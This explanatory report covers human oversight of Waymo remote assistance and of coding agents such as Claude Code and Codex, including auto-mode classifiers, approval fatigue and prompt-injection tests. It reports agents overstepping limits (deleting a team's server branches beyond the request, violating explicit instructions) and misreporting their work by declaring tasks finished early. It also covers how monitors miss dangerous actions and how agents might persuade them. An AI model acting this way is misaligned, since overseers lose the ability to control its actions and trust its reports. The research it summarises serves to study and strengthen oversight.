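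Waymo has not published how its software weighs an answer, so the real calculation may look nothing like this. But any such rule needs an estimate of how accurate assistants are on each kind of question, just as learning to defer does. An assistant who is right 99% of the time about cones may be worse at judging flashing lights on video. Waymo measures how correctly and quickly its assistants handle requests, and withdraws their certification at once for mistakes, but it has not released the measurements.

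Some companies' cars ask for approval instead. Motional's cars can send a proposed plan, which the assistant approves or replaces with another path. May Mobility's assistants can approve manoeuvres outside the car's normal limits. Giving approval puts assistants in the same position as people in the advice experiments, who often accepted wrong recommendations. The car still makes a final check, but the same picture of the scene may have misled both the car and the assistant.

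### A recall for a different fault

Waymo had recalled its software over school buses before the Austin incident. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, describes a fault that didn't depend on advice from remote staff. Waymo's cars are meant to avoid blocking buses. After an update in the late summer of 2025 changed how the software predicted other vehicles' movements, some cars stopped for a school bus, then drove on because the software wrongly classified them as blocking it.

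The company's engineers found the cause in October and installed a fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles between November 5 and 17. The car in Austin passed the bus eight weeks later. Fixing how the software handles blocking buses would not stop a remote staff member from giving a wrong answer.

More incidents followed. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that Austin's school district had counted 24 violations by mid-January and asked Waymo to stay off the roads while school buses were running. Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports a further case on March 25.

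In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

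The query is meant partly to establish what caused the later incidents, so it is too early to blame them on remote assistants. It is not a finding that the correction failed. Since January, neither Waymo nor the NTSB has announced a change in how the cars treat an assistant's answer. The NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* still listed the Austin case as ongoing in April, and the agency intends to issue safety recommendations.

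### Whether the answers train the cars

An assistant's answer could improve the driving software, just as an operator's corrections improve a robot arm. Of the seven companies, only Motional told Markey that it can use remote assistance this way. It wrote that path plans that people have reviewed can become training data for the whole fleet and reduce the need for help.

Motional also offers some evidence of progress. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions were about getting round unusual stationary obstacles, and by 2026 only about 6% were. The company attributes the change to better lane changing and avoidance, but does not say how much of that improvement came from training on assistants' plans. These percentages also don't measure the number of requests. If Motional's cars once made 100 requests a month and now make 1,000, requests about obstacles have fallen only from 90 to 60.

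Waymo logs and audits every interaction, and reports that its cars request help less often per mile than they used to. It does not state whether it uses the answers as training data. Aurora reviews recorded sessions to improve its product, which could mean retraining the software or only changing the interface. When May Mobility finds a session that an assistant could have handled better, it builds a simulation of the event to train its staff. It does not state in its letter whether it also uses these sessions to train the car's software.

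Training on unchecked answers would be risky. A car trained on the images from Austin, stored with the answer "No", would learn that a bus with flashing lights and extended stop arms is not a reason to wait. A mistake that affected one car for a few seconds could then spread to the whole fleet. Motional's review step is therefore important, although a reviewer who sees the same unclear video may make the same mistake.

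### Rules for remote assistants

The United States has no general federal standards for remote assistance, according to Markey's report, but some companies already work under specific requirements. In its letter, Zoox cites California rules on training remote staff and a federal exemption that lets the company use remote guidance if it meets training and reporting conditions.

States and cities have begun to propose more rules. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) analyses a bill that would set requirements for remote assistants and civil penalties for violations. Rogers's *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize* (2026) describes a bill, revised in November, that would let Washington, DC, limit remote operators' hours, set how many cars each may support, and require them to hold a driving licence. Texas has concentrated on emergencies,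 and EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) describes new rules that require driverless fleets to have licences and emergency response plans.

A limit on cars per assistant would make long queues less likely, but would not by itself make the answers more accurate. A rule on where assistants work would not have prevented the mistake in Austin. One federal proposal, the BUILD America 250 Act of May 2026, would nevertheless require remote staff for driverless trucks to be in the United States or its territories, according to Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026). Another, the draft SELF DRIVE Act, could weaken state rules. FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking* (2026) quotes a lawyer who expects it to cut them "to tatters".

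Two of Markey's proposals concern what companies must disclose. His AV Safety Data Act, which the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced in January, would make companies report miles driven and unplanned stops. Those figures would show how often cars get stuck, but not how often they ask for help and carry on. In March, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) promised a second bill, on the location and qualifications of remote staff, delays and reporting. The office did not specify whether companies would have to report how often remote assistants are wrong and how often the cars reject their advice. Outsiders need both figures to judge whether the cars rely on that advice appropriately.

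## Coding agents and the permission to act

A robotaxi's software determines when it requests help from a person, but someone who works with a coding agent has more control. The agent, a program built on a language model, reads and edits files and runs commands until it has finished a task. Its user can interrupt it at any moment and may have to approve each step. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, cite surveys in which the share of developers using such agents rose from 31% in 2025 to 59% in April 2026.

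### Who decides whether to delete a branch

*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by the AI company Anthropic, describes an incident in which a user asked the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to "clean up old branches." A branch is a separate version of a project's code in which someone works on a change. Some branches exist only on a programmer's computer, while others are on a server that the whole team uses. Claude Code listed the branches on the server, selected those whose names fitted a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

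The product's documentation, Anthropic's *permission modes*, describes several ways to divide such a decision:

| Arrangement | What happens to the delete command |
|---|---|
| Manual approval | Claude Code shows the command and waits for the user to approve or reject it |
| Plan first | Claude Code investigates and writes a plan, which the user approves or sends back |
| Full automatic approval | The command runs at once |
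| Auto mode | A second model checks the command and blocks it if it seems to go beyond the request |

The user can interrupt in any of these modes, though a deletion may finish before anyone reacts. Claude Code can also stop and ask whether the user wanted the branches on the server deleted too, the same choice between acting and asking that LookOut made. It can start actions and return a decision to the user, but it has no authority to take control from the user, so it does not fully meet Jiang and Arkin's condition for a mixed-initiative system.

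### Anthropic's study of its own users

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions, from late 2025 to early 2026, with Claude Code and other agents that use Anthropic's models. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the sessions, so they had the language model Claude sort the tasks by complexity and classify the reasons for stopping. They measured Claude Code's work in turns, each of which begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds.

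| Measure | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (users with under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% (more experienced users) |
| Human interventions per session, Anthropic staff | 5.4 (August) | 3.3 (December) |

Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The researchers also found that it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it, and that its questions increased faster than their interruptions as tasks became more complex.

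When Claude Code stopped, it did so to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to clarify a vague request in 13%, and to get approval before acting in 11%. The researchers take the rise in questions on harder tasks as a sign that the agent has some sense of its own uncertainty, but acknowledge that it may ask needless questions or stop at the wrong moments.

### Session logs from outside the company

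*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish them. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns. Users interrupted more often, in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. Baumann and colleagues point out that the agent stopped far less often than in Anthropic's study. Their developers all work on public projects, and the two teams may have counted questions differently, so it is hard to tell which figure is more typical.

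Interruptions are also a small part of how people correct these agents. Users objected after about 46% of turns, when the agent had stopped, for example by reporting that something did not work. A study that counts only approvals and interruptions therefore misses most corrections.

These corrections still miss some problems. When the agent wrote over 99% of the code that users finally saved to the project, users kept 65% of the lines it produced, compared with 56% when they wrote some of the code themselves. But an automatic scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines when the agent wrote nearly all the code, and 0.15 when users wrote some of it. Accepting more code that contains more weaknesses looks like over-reliance, although the projects may also have differed.

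Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, combined an earlier release of these logs with a larger set of sessions, most of them from agents built into code editors, such as Cursor and GitHub Copilot. They used a language model to find breakdowns, defined as cases where the developer visibly objected to something, in 20,574 sessions. About 90% of the breakdowns created extra work for the developer or reduced their trust, but did no irreversible damage. In 38% of breakdowns the agent had violated an explicit instruction, and in 23% it had misreported its own work, for instance by declaring a task finished too early.

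Developers had to explicitly correct 91% of the breakdowns that were visibly fixed. This figure overstates how often agents needed correction, because the researchers could not count mistakes that an agent noticed and repaired before anyone complained. More worryingly, breakdowns tended to persist from one session to the next in the same project, which suggests that a correction often has no effect after the session ends.

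### Whether experience makes trust more appropriate

Anthropic's researchers interpret the combined rise in automatic approval and interruptions as a change of strategy. New users check each action before it runs, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If they step in at the right times, their trust has become more appropriate. But several other explanations also fit the figures.

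The experienced users may be different kinds of people from the new ones, because the study compares accounts with different numbers of sessions. It includes only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had to start about five a day. People who found the agent untrustworthy had presumably stopped using it long before reaching 750. The user base also doubled between January and mid-February, so the newcomers at the end of the study may not resemble those at the start.

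Preference could explain part of the rise in automatic approval. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, and some users may have wanted to give it more independence from the beginning but taken a while to change the setting. In a survey of 203 developers by Wu and colleagues, differences between developers accounted for 28% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave their agents, while differences between activities, such as testing and planning, accounted for only 2%.

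The change in approvals also seems too small to explain the rise in interruptions by itself. Suppose users interrupt at one fixed rate in sessions with automatic approval and at another in all other sessions, however experienced they are. To get from 5% to 9% as the share of automatic sessions goes from 20% to 40%, those rates would have to be 21% and 1%:

0.2 × 21% + 0.8 × 1% = 5%

0.4 × 21% + 0.6 × 1% = 9%

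This check is rough because some sessions have many more turns than others, but a twenty-fold difference is hard to believe, so something else must have changed too. Anthropic's researchers suggest that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

A higher rate of interruption also does not mean that people catch more mistakes. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing context or a correction. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. The study did not count the mistakes that users failed to stop, so it cannot distinguish people who interrupt at the right moments from people who just interrupt a lot. The same problem arose with the two operators who each followed a machine in 90 of 100 cases.

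The figures for Anthropic's own staff are more encouraging, because the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled while interventions fell. If the agent made fewer mistakes, the staff were right to intervene less. However, growing trust can also make people slower to take over, and Anthropic's staff are not typical users because their company makes the agent.

In other agents built with Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. One might expect the opposite if trust closely followed risk. The researchers attribute the difference to the impracticality of approving every step of a task that has hundreds.

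In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions without close review, and were no more likely to use safeguards. This gives little support to the idea that people who grant more freedom check more carefully elsewhere. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of everyone else, which was not a significant difference. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of those who had not. That gap remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents.

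These are people's own accounts of their habits, and developers' impressions of working with AI can be quite wrong. Wu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Becker and colleagues in which experienced developers believed AI tools had made them faster, though they had taken 19% longer. It is also reasonable to approve a familiar, low-risk command without studying it.

### Approval fatigue

People who must approve dozens of commands an hour may stop reading them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of its plans, so they evidently read some of what it shows them.

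A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If three commands in 100 were dangerous and users rejected exactly those three, they would approve 97% without making a mistake.

An experiment that Anthropic commissioned provides more direct evidence. A research company gave 1,053 paid testers a coding session with Claude Code and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

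The testers had no code of their own to lose, so people may be more careful at work. But the drop during a session is what fatigue would produce, so someone who turns the prompts off may only be tired of them. This weakens the case for treating automatic approval as a sign of trust.

### A classifier in the user's place

Anthropic's response was auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, screens actions so that the user doesn't have to. The company first offered it as an option, then made it the default for most subscribers in August 2026. It works in four steps:

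1. Actions that Anthropic considers routine, such as reading a file, run without a check.
2. For the rest, the classifier gives a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking.
3. If the quick check flags an action, the classifier reasons about it more carefully and makes the final decision.
4. If it blocks the action, Claude Code receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions again.

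The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations because the agent might write a persuasive justification for a bad action. In the advice experiments, persuasive explanations similarly often led people to accept wrong answers. In tests, the classifier judged dangerous actions less accurately when it could also read the agent's messages and command results.

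Anthropic published these error rates when it introduced the mode:

| Test | Quick check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions by staff) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions allowed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to send private data out allowed (1,000 artificial cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The careful check cuts the number of wrong blocks from 850 to 40 in every 10,000 harmless actions, but it nearly triples the share of dangerous actions that get through, to 17%. That figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 9% and 30%.

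Some of those 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused an action, so users' refusals helped Anthropic test the system. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to the action. Anthropic concedes that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand.

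The experiment with paid testers suggests that few people are that careful. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers blocked only six that the classifier would have allowed, so requiring both approvals would have raised the total to just 943. A second check by a tired person therefore adds very little, though an alert expert might catch more.

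Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

### Critics and competitors

The classifier did much worse in an outside test with vague requests. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 tasks, such as cancelling old computing jobs, in which the permitted targets closely resembled forbidden ones. Auto mode allowed 81% of the unsafe actions and blocked 20% of the safe ones. The classifier allowed 70% even of the unsafe actions it reviewed.

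Ji and colleagues stress that their result does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they set out to find hard cases and Anthropic measured accidental ones in ordinary work. They also tested the April version of the classifier, and Anthropic has since given it more information about the projects it protects. Still, requests like "clean up old branches" are common in real work, and a classifier cannot determine what the user meant by analyzing the command more closely.

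In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that constant approval requests do not make people safe and that the classifier is the better solution. He points out that the classifier still misses 11% of dangerous commands, and he worries most about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a web page or file that it reads.

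Anthropic had commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test this, and none of 720 attacks succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. But even without screening, only 0.09% succeeded on average, so the models themselves provided most of the protection in this test. Willison wants more independent confirmation. He would rather limit what an agent can reach, so that it can do little harm even if it is deceived.

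OpenAI's Codex already combines such a limit with a reviewer. It works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit the project's files but not, for example, use the network freely. When it needs to do something outside the sandbox, a separate agent decides whether to allow it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions at OpenAI:

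| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox | 9,280 |
| Reviewer approved | 713 |
| Reviewer refused, and Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Reviewer refused, and Codex asked the user | 3 |

With manual approval, a person would have had to answer 720 requests instead of three. In artificial tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of actions that dangerously exceeded the agent's task. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer guarantees nothing and that their own testers misled it. In the Trajectory Labs test, 5.8% of attacks succeeded against Codex with this reviewer. A competitor paid for that comparison, and OpenAI has since released a new version of the reviewer.

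### When developers want a question

Approving actions is only part of how developers supervise agents. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers, most of them at Microsoft, for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). The developers set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it, watched it run and reviewed the results. They aimed for efficient supervision and accepted that it would be imperfect, for example by treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was right. Some developers hand part of the reviewing to other agents. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) quotes one who said that "agents and humans catch different types of errors."

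Supervising coding agents is tiring even when they save time. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% of developers said agents had reduced their workload, but 63% found at least half of the ten listed supervision activities very or extremely demanding.

Few developers want to be interrupted constantly. Of the 21 experienced users surveyed for *Hedwig* (2026), a proposed system for adjusting an agent's autonomy, 11 preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted to hear from it only when something risky or unexpected happened. In the larger survey, 65% of developers wanted a check before changes to critical or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted one when their instructions were ambiguous.

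A classifier helps more with the first of these wishes than with the second. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they intervened, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 34% said it was about to run a risky command. An agent that builds the wrong feature may never do anything a classifier would block, but a question at the start could save an hour of work. Yet according to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode also nudges Claude to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions, unless the user's request explicitly depends on them. Six months before the company made this mode the default, its researchers had described the agent's own stops as an important kind of oversight.
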